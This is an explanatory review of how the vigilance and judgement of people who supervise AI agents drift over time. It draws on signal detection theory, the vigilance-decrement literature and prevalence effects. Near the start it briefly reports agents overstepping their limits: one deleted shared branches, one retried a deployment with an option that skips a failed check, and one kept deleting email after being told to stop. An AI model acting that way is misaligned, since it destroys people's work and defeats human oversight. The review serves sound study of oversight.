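# Value and vigilance drift in people who supervise AI agents for long periods

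## What overseers of AI agents do and what can drift

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so companies and private users often make sure a person can object. An overseer is a person who approves, watches or reviews the actions of an agent or any other automated system. Some overseers do this as a job, but very often the overseer is the person who gave the agent its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the strain of this double role, in which the user wants the work done but must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to.

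This safeguard depends on the person's judgement, which can change over hours or months. An overseer may notice fewer bad actions than before (vigilance drift) or may come to accept actions they would once have refused (standard drift, also known as value drift). Researchers have studied human supervision of automation for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, but work on people who supervise AI agents is much newer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, rather than from studies that followed overseers over time.

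### Three forms of supervision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output and intervening when there is reason to. Oversight of AI agents takes three common forms, which differ mainly in how much the overseer sees and how early.

Approving single actions is the most fine-grained of these tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default. Before running a command or changing a file, it asked the user to approve that action in a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what an overseer has to catch, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern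 to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A command that tidies up and one that destroys shared work can differ by only a word or two, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would take over most of them on several subscription plans.

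An overseer who watches a run live lets the agent proceed and steps in if something looks wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had to step in when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was working on her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot on his weblog. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its working record, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version, and her instruction was lost. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Gaube and colleagues stress that an overseer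 needs both understanding and control. Yue saw what was happening at that point but lacked the means to act on it, so this was a failure of oversight but not a case of drift.

In the remaining form of oversight, the overseer reviews finished work or logs and sees little or nothing until the agent is done. According to Anthropic, agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, do research overnight and leave pull requests for people to look at in the morning. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer's load had doubled, and the human review that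 remained was increasingly approval without comment. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat.

Sometimes nobody reviews the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code and found that a person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically lower for pull requests with such traces, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with a few prolific people than with how reviewers in general treat code from an AI.

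### Drift and justified relaxation

Another of Anthropic's incidents helps distinguish the possible changes. An agent's command to deploy new software failed an automatic check, and the agent retried with an option that skips it. Suppose an overseer refuses such a request in March and approves one in September.

In September, the overseer may no longer read far enough along the line to see the option. This is vigilance drift, a decline over time in how many bad actions an overseer notices. Or the overseer may see the option but now regard skipping the check as normal. This is standard drift, a change over time in what an overseer counts as acceptable. A third possibility is that the agent now skips the check only where the check itself is broken, and the overseer, having confirmed this over many cases, reasonably spends less time on such requests. This is justified relaxation, in which a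 person checks less because the agent has become more reliable.

When an overseer has good reason to relax, they may catch a smaller share of bad actions and still leave everyone safer. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the overseer catches 84 of the bad ones, 16 get through. If a better agent proposes only 10 bad actions and a less attentive overseer catches half, five get through. The catch rate has dropped from 84% to 50%, but the harm has also fallen, provided that the remaining bad actions are no worse than the old ones. A lower catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that the overseer is at fault. That depends on whether they checked less because of evidence about the agent.

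That evidence also has to come from work similar to what the agent will be doing. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks. Checking less was reasonable on the test inbox but not on the real one, where the volume of mail set off the failure.

In practice the three are hard to separate. Anthropic reported earlier that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%, so refusals fell from about 7% to 3%. Users may have read the prompts less closely, or read them as closely as before but been less bothered by what they read. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, in which case users were right to refuse less. The mix of users and prompts may have changed as well. The approval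 rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

The flat revert rate in the study by He and colleagues looks like better evidence, and it lends some support to the view that reviewers' relaxation is justified. However, developers revert only the faults that somebody has found. If reviewers notice less, some faults will remain undiscovered, which could keep the revert rate flat for quite a while.

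How quickly a change appears helps somewhat in identifying its cause. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a laboratory task in which detection falls within three minutes of continuous watching. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a single session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The change in code review that He and colleagues recorded took months. A team may take years to loosen its rules, and by then newcomers learn the looser version as the rule. These processes can occur in the same person at the same time. A night's sleep might undo a decline that built up over an afternoon, but it will hardly change what a team regards as normal.

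### Signal detection theory

A count of an overseer's objections doesn't show how often the overseer objects to harmless things. Signal detection theory accounts for both. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and later applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) extended it to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

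The overseer decides whether each action is bad. Objecting to a bad action is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Objecting to a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of bad actions the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless actions the overseer objects to. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe the performance completely.

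The theory assumes that each action gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the overseer objects whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Bad actions look more suspicious on average. But some of them look innocent, some harmless ones look alarming, and attention fluctuates, so the impressions from each group spread out into a bell curve and the two curves overlap. Performance then depends on how far apart the curves lie and on where the overseer puts the threshold. The distance between the curves is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"): how well the person tells bad cases from good ones, whatever his or her readiness to object. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c: how much evidence the person needs before objecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

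d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. When c is zero, the threshold lies where the two curves cross and the person leans neither way. A positive c means the person leans towards letting things pass.

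Suppose an overseer judges 100 bad and 100 harmless actions, and objects to 84 of the bad ones and 16 of the harmless ones. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. Some months later, the same overseer judges 100 equally difficult bad actions and objects to only 69. Whether the overseer's ability to tell bad actions from harmless ones has changed depends on the number of false alarms.

| What happened | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
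|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
| Only the criterion moved | 69% | 7% | about 2 | about 0.5 |
| Only sensitivity fell | 69% | 31% | about 1 | 0 |
| The person ignored 18% of cases | 69% | 13% | about 1.6 | about 0.3 |

If false alarms drop to 7%, the overseer can still tell good actions from bad as well as before but wants more evidence before objecting. If they rise to 31%, the overseer is as ready to object as before but confuses good and bad actions more often. The bottom row is easy to misread. A person who lets 18% of all cases through without looking loses the same fraction of hits and of false alarms (0.84 × 0.82 is 0.69, and 0.16 × 0.82 is 0.13). The formulas then return what looks like a moderate loss of sensitivity and a moderate shift of criterion, although neither changed in the cases the person did look at.

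*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment in which 356 participants demanded more evidence and had more lapses of attention over time. The experiment found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The paper also reanalyzed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a statistical model of the wrong form.

The right remedy depends on whether an overseer's criterion or sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, and factories have adopted remedies that would not work if the cause were declining sensitivity. Overall accuracy can hide such a change. In the example above, the change in criterion alone lowers the overseer's accuracy only from 84% to 81%, while misses nearly double from 16 to 31. If only one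 action in a hundred were bad, accuracy would rise to about 93%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the design of AI advice can shift how much evidence a human expert requires, and that measures of accuracy or of agreement with the AI do not reveal the shift.

Changes in d′ and c do not correspond neatly to vigilance drift and standard drift, respectively. A higher c may mean that the overseer has grown more tolerant, or only that he or she now expects bad actions to be rare and wants stronger evidence before judging an action bad. Standard drift can also lower d′. Suppose an overseer stops objecting to one kind of bad action, which makes up 18% of the bad ones, and judges everything else as before. Hits fall to 69% and false alarms stay at 16%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.25. Measured against the original rules, the overseer seems to have become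 less perceptive, but he or she may still see the offending actions as clearly as ever. Finding out would require asking what the overseer noticed as well as what he or she refused.

The formulas separate sensitivity from criterion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and researchers cannot tell from yes-or-no answers alone whether they are. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers commonly add half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to the number of cases of each type, before calculating. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that when false alarms start close to zero, they can hardly fall further, so a stricter demand for evidence becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity. This problem seems especially relevant to agents, because overseers who approve nearly everything may well start with almost no false alarms.

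### Mechanisms of drift

Psychology and accident research suggest several mechanisms that could shift an overseer's judgement, though for some of them researchers still disagree about what exactly changes. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of work on watchkeeping, describes the view that sensitivity falls when events come fast and only the criterion shifts when they come slowly. However, the experiment with 356 participants used a fast pace and found no loss of sensitivity. The time scales below are rough.

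| Mechanism | What drifts | How fast | In whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement: detection falls during one period of watching | Criterion and lapses of attention; sensitivity disputed | Minutes to hours | One person |
| Low prevalence: bad actions are rare | Mainly the criterion | Within a session, as the person learns how rare they are | One person |
| Alert fatigue: response to alerts declines after many false, trivial or repeated ones | How closely the person reads | One session to months | One person |
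| Automation complacency: the person checks too little because the system has usually worked | How much the person checks; over longer periods, skill | Hours to months; skill more slowly | One person |
| Normalization of deviance: a group accepts departures from its own rules because nothing bad has followed | The shared standard | Months to years | A group |
| Moral disengagement: people find ways to take part in harm without blaming themselves | The personal standard, through excuses | From a single decision to years | One person, often with a group's help |
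| Desensitization: reactions to harmful content or conduct weaken with exposure | Emotional or moral reaction, and possibly the standard | One session to months | One person |

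## The fall in detection during a single watch

People who watch for rare events tend to catch fewer of them as a single watch goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A radar operator who spots most of the faint echoes in the first 15 minutes may spot noticeably fewer an hour later, even though the echoes are no fainter.

Sleepiness can make the decrement worse but is a separate condition. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vigilance, which has a particular target, from arousal, the body's general state of wakefulness. A person can be wide awake and still stop attending to the screen. Alert fatigue is also different from the decrement because it depends on alerts, whereas the watcher in a vigilance task usually gets none and has to find the signal unaided.

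### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why trained British radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory task that reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen but little else about the job. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers had to report each double jump, which happened 12 times every 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements.

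In the results Mackworth published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). Later studies with other tasks typically found that the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the smooth group-average curve, so it can't be used to predict the minute at which a given overseer becomes unreliable.

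A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored detection completely. Telling observers how they were doing reduced or removed the decrement, as did interrupting them with a telephone call. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, but *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives details that complicate this. The telephone message, which came after an hour, encouraged observers to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Mackworth gave other observers a second display, on which an aircraft would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them in advance to be on high alert and expect more signals then. They did no better. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the telephone call worked because of what was said or because it interrupted the watch.

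### Criterion or sensitivity

In 1963 two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to test whether hit rates fell because of lower sensitivity (d′) or a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and they reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady, but hits did not decline in their study, which weakens their evidence. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, which ruled out reluctance to report a signal because observers had to pick the interval that contained the pause.

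Two years later Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, with a flash every 3.5 seconds and a confidence rating for each one, and again found no fall in d′. Jane Mackworth then compared her smooth clock with the jumping clock of 1948 and found a loss of sensitivity only with the smooth one. So most of the original and most famous decrement was probably not a loss of sensitivity.

To reconcile the findings, Raja Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity (d′) declines only when events come fast, at intervals of about 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer must compare each event with a standard held in memory. He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute over 45 minutes. Some listeners had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do from the sound alone. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which required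 them to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every combination of task and speed, but d′ fell only when the sounds came fast and listeners had to remember the standard.

In 1995 See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with 138 experimental conditions, that contradicted this rule. For each condition they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, a substantial decline. For signals that consisted of a physical change, such as a brighter light, the effect was 0.72 in tasks that met both of Parasuraman's criteria, 0.74 in fast tasks that needed no remembered standard, and 0.91 in slow tasks that needed none, though the last figure comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity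 were much more widespread than earlier reviewers had believed.

More recent work has questioned whether those losses were real. Observers in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms, which creates the ambiguity that Skinner and Giesbrecht point out. To address this problem, Thomson and colleagues had participants watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which are hard to mistake for animals. The other group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, as often as they saw targets. When the researchers pooled all the responses, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only targets with lures, where there were enough false alarms to measure, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer appeared to fall.

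People may also stop looking, and the standard formulas don't separate these lapses from changes in judgement. Researchers have since used statistical models that estimate lapses separately. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the first of these studies found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but later ones found robust evidence only for the criterion and the lapses. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked participants to label every image "short" or "long" according to how long it had stayed on the screen, so that a missing answer would show a lapse. The criterion rose over successive blocks of about five minutes, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. Participants also skipped more images as time went on, but this did not account for the shift in criterion.

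On balance, the evidence now favours a stricter criterion together with lapses of attention, but it is too early to rule out some loss of sensitivity. Critics of Thomson and colleagues objected that they had overlooked much of the older literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees. Jane Mackworth's forced-choice result is also hard to explain by a change in criterion, though lapses could have produced it. The distinction has some practical importance for overseeing agents, because an overseer with a stricter criterion may have noticed a bad action and had a doubt about it, while one whose attention has lapsed has no doubt to report.

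### Overload, underload and motivation

People asked to rate the work of watching a pointer reported a heavy mental load, as Grier (2003) notes, although the job looks easy and psychologists long assumed that the decrement came from having too little to do. This finding is the starting point for overload theories, according to which continuous discrimination uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can restore them. The decrement was steeper in several experiments when the task was harder, and sleep loss also makes it worse, which supports these theories.

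According to underload theories, monotony leads people to carry out the task mindlessly or to turn their attention to their own thoughts. These theories also have experimental support. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as a watch goes on, and in some studies they did better when the task was more varied or they had a second task. One experiment found a marked decrement under both low and high mental load but none at a level in between. This result would reconcile the two kinds of theory, but other researchers have not always replicated it.

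Other theories attribute the decline to motivation. According to the opportunity-cost account, people's capacity stays the same, but they keep weighing the value of the task, mostly unconsciously, against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. As the task seems less worthwhile, they put less effort into it. Rewards do improve performance, but only briefly. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decline is largely an artefact of experimenters imposing a watch on people who have no reason of their own to keep it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance, where the watch has a real purpose.

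Unlike these accounts, an older idea directly explains why the criterion should become stricter. On this view, observers begin by overestimating how common signals are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes a self-reinforcing version, in which an observer who reports fewer signals comes to believe that there are fewer, and so demands still more evidence before reporting the next one.

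### Professionals at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers in laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real work. A British report from 1944, which gave few details of its method, found that detection dropped after 30 minutes in radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes in those searching for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decrement. Airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour and could choose when to take a break caught as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute shifts, although a decrement developed when the images came at a high rate.

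Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who read breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace, with a median of 36 seconds per case. The researchers tracked performance over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers that the experts found did not change significantly. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from about 74 to 55 seconds. Their criterion for recall had become stricter, but the women they no longer recalled were nearly all healthy. In the trial, two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders, and the same trends appeared in both orders, so the mix of women early and late in a batch can't explain them.

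This is the best evidence that experienced people can work for an hour or two without a serious loss in detection, but it doesn't exclude a modest one. The study estimated how the odds of detecting a cancer changed with every five further cases. Over 200 cases, the margin of error compounds to a range from about a fifth lower odds to about 3% higher. A study of 148 Norwegian radiologists found a small decline. By the hundredth case, they detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers' criterion for flagging a case shifted in both countries, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because readers there started from a different threshold.

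Physiological measurements are a poor substitute for detection scores here. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of ten professional air traffic controllers as they supervised simulated traffic for 45 minutes at a time. A vigilance index based on these recordings fell, but the researchers did not report whether the controllers missed anything.

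### From the clock to the agent

An observer who looked away could miss the double jump of Mackworth's pointer, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971, from the studies then available, that detection does not decline over a watch when the signals persist. An overseer can also usually spend as long on a prompt as it needs, whereas laboratory events arrive on the machine's schedule, and experiments suggest that control over the pace helps. The overseer would lose much of this advantage if an agent produced prompts faster than a person can read them, as the baggage screeners did when images arrived at a high rate.

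Laboratory tasks also require very little thought. Even those that See and colleagues classed as cognitive rather than sensory involved work like spotting a zero among blurred digits. An overseer may have to judge whether a command to delete old branches reaches beyond the user's own machine, which requires working out what the command does and what the user wanted. A decline in noticing small changes on a display is weak evidence about whether that kind of reasoning also declines.

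One flight simulator experiment used a task fairly similar to answering permission prompts. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, had 18 people supervise an automated aircraft that chose whether to turn left or right around obstacles. After each choice, the simulation froze until the person marked it as correct or wrong. Over sessions of about 75 minutes, with 150 decisions in each, participants became much sleepier and more bored, yet they judged 97.6% of the choices correctly and did no worse at the end than at the beginning. But the conditions made it easier to perform well, because the task was easy, participants had a break after every 25 decisions, and errors were common, at 40% of the automated choices.

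The vigilance decrement is thus a doubtful explanation for how people behave when they approve prompts one at a time. The drop in refusals within a session of Anthropic's experiment looks like a decrement, but inattention alone would leave a prompt unanswered. The bad action goes ahead only if the person approves it, and approving without reading is closer to alert fatigue. Reviewing finished code is more like reading X-rays, because the material stays in place and the reviewer sets the pace. But the English experts had to read the X-rays of at least 5,000 women a year, and a developer who reviews code between other tasks may not perform as steadily.

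The laboratory findings seem most likely to apply to live monitoring of many agents. Lines of activity, most of them harmless, scroll past at a speed the agents set, and an action may have taken effect before the overseer reads about it. The overseer must also compare each line with a remembered instruction, a looser form of the comparison in Parasuraman's rule. The lines also arrive at irregular intervals, and National Academies Press describes experiments in which irregular timing made detection worse because observers could no longer rest between events.

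The effect of adding more agents is less clear. Jerison had observers watch three displays at once and found that detection began to fall from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources over several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although observers missed a fair number of signals throughout. A steady detection rate may therefore mean only that the overseer was missing things from the start.

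An experiment with a single fault is perhaps the closest match to watching a usually reliable agent. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. More participants noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, except in a group whose only task was a complex form of monitoring. That group caught the failure equally often in both periods.

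## How the rarity of bad actions changes judgement

When an agent is reliable, the share of reviewed cases that are bad, called prevalence, might be one in a hundred or far lower. Rarity can change people's judgement however long they have been watching, and experiments have found two opposite effects. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category as its clear examples become rare, so they start objecting to cases they used to accept.

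The word "strict" is confusing here. A stricter criterion (a higher c) means fewer objections, whereas stricter standards, in the everyday sense, mean more.

### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered displays, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage, for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

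*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which about half the trials contained a target with one in which 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. The shift grew with the gap in prevalence and was not reliably smaller in professionals such as radiologists than in novices. The true average is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported the most extreme shifts, which suggests that weak results were less likely to be published. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. These limitations leave much more doubt about the size of the shift than about its direction.

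People also respond faster when targets are rare, and some misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. As prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% without the key but only from 4% to 10% with it, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, write that the evidence has not supported slips as a general explanation. Slips still seem a plausible risk for someone who answers a long run of permission prompts with the same keystroke, since the command may run before they can withdraw the approval.

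One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-security game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of the game's searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, an overseer who reliably catches an agent's everyday faults may miss a kind of bad action that almost never occurs, such as sending a password to an outside server.

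### Prevalence-induced concept change

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers gradually reduced the share of dots from the blue half of the range for some students, from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant share did not change their judgements, so time on task can't explain the shift.

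The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to answer consistently. A $10 prize for the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened it but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, the opposite happened, and students called fewer of the intermediate shades blue.

In another of the experiments, which was much closer to oversight, 84 students played the part of a review board that decides whether scientists may carry out studies on people. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from several hundred Americans. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause itching. Each student judged 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third.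 For the others, it fell from a third in the first 96 proposals to about 4% in the last 72, and these students came to reject ambiguous proposals more often. The paper shows the size of this change only in a graph. It gives no d′ or c, because these measures require a correct answer for each case and the proposals had none.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, repeated this design with 138 students and short written descriptions of behaviour. As descriptions of clear mental illness became rarer, students classed more of the remaining descriptions as signs of illness. The effect was small, and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that people widen a category as examples of it become rarer is therefore weaker for complex written material than for colours.

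According to range-frequency theory, people judge a case partly by how it ranks among the cases they have seen. Once the worst proposals have nearly disappeared, a middling one is among the worst that remain. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that this theory can predict the size and time course of the shift in colour judgements. It also found that which colours were common influenced people who only rated how similar colours looked and named no category, which suggests that the shift involves more than the choice of label.

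### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues reproduced both effects with the same dots. They analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without any. In both conditions, the share of dots from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. People then called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue when they had none, as in Levari's experiments. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both conditions.

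Their explanation is that people who get feedback notice their errors, while people who don't notice only their answers. Suppose a person catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of everything else. If 500 of 1,000 cases are targets, this person makes 80 misses and 80 false alarms. If only 100 are targets, the same person makes 16 misses and 144 false alarms. With feedback, they learn that nine in ten of their errors are false alarms and may reasonably decide to flag fewer cases. Without it, they notice only that they now flag 228 cases instead of 500, so they may suspect that they have become too lenient and start flagging more.

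In a second experiment, with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy, people widened the category only if the round without feedback came first. Those who began with feedback kept the high criterion they had learned.

Feedback made a similar difference in visual search. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that gave feedback after every answer. Feedback summarised at the end of a block made no reliable difference, but all the data on it came from one publication.

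People can also learn how rare targets are without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff told participants when targets would be rare but gave them no feedback, and misses still rose. Beliefs about prevalence may therefore matter more than feedback. That can't be the full explanation, because Levari's students widened their idea of blue even after an explicit warning. However, the warning did not say how rare blue dots would become, and nobody had told the students exactly where blue begins.

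### Experts and realistic images

With realistic images, the effect of feedback has replicated well, but the widening without feedback has not. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of a medical-image app, who decided whether skin lesions were cancers or harmless moles. Cancers made up either half or a fifth of the images in a round. With feedback, people had a higher criterion and missed more cancers when cancer was rarer. Without feedback, the criterion fell from 0.34 to 0.31 when cancer was rarer, a change in Levari's direction but small enough to be chance.

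Feedback also affected the round after the one in which people received it. After a round with rare cancers and feedback, people demanded more evidence in their next round as well. Wolfe found no sign that this faded with the delay between rounds, which was more than a day for some people. People demanded less evidence after a round with common cancers and feedback. Rounds without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. Medical training made no visible difference to these effects, but only one participant was a dermatologist, so the study can't show how specialists would behave.

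In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) did test people in their own field, comparing 21 laboratory professionals, mostly medical technologists, with 25 novices at recognising abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups raised their criterion if they got feedback, though the professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Professionals who started without feedback already had an average criterion of 0.37, while novices who started without it averaged close to zero. The professionals may have learned from clinical work to expect abnormal cells to be rare.

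*Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023) offers weak evidence that such expectations matter. Doctors and medical students judged sets of X-ray images without feedback. Some sets contained 80% fractures and others 20%. Specialists who see hip fractures in their daily work had a higher criterion for the set with fewer fractures (0.05 against −0.07). The other participants had a lower criterion for that set (−0.11 against 0.00). The difference between the two groups was just large enough to be statistically significant, but neither group's own change was significant.

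### How much evidence an overseer should need

An overseer who objects less when bad actions are rare is not necessarily making a mistake. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion in terms of a likelihood ratio, β: how many times likelier the overseer's impression would be if the action were bad than if it were harmless. The overseer should object when this ratio is higher than

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

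where p is the prevalence of bad actions. The formula follows from comparing two expected costs. Letting an action pass costs something only if the action is bad, and objecting costs something only if it is harmless. Before looking at the action, the overseer knows that the odds of it being harmless are (1 − p)/p. The evidence has to outweigh these odds, but it needs to do so by less if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

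If 1% of actions are bad, the odds that an action is harmless are 99 to 1. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold β* is 99 × 1/99 = 1. This is the same threshold as when good and bad actions are equally common and both errors are equally harmful. The rarity of bad actions therefore does not by itself justify objecting less.

When the two bell curves are equally wide, the best c is ln(β*) / d′. The table applies this formula to an overseer with a d′ of 2.

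| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β* | Best c | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 10 | 1.2 | 44% | 1.6% |

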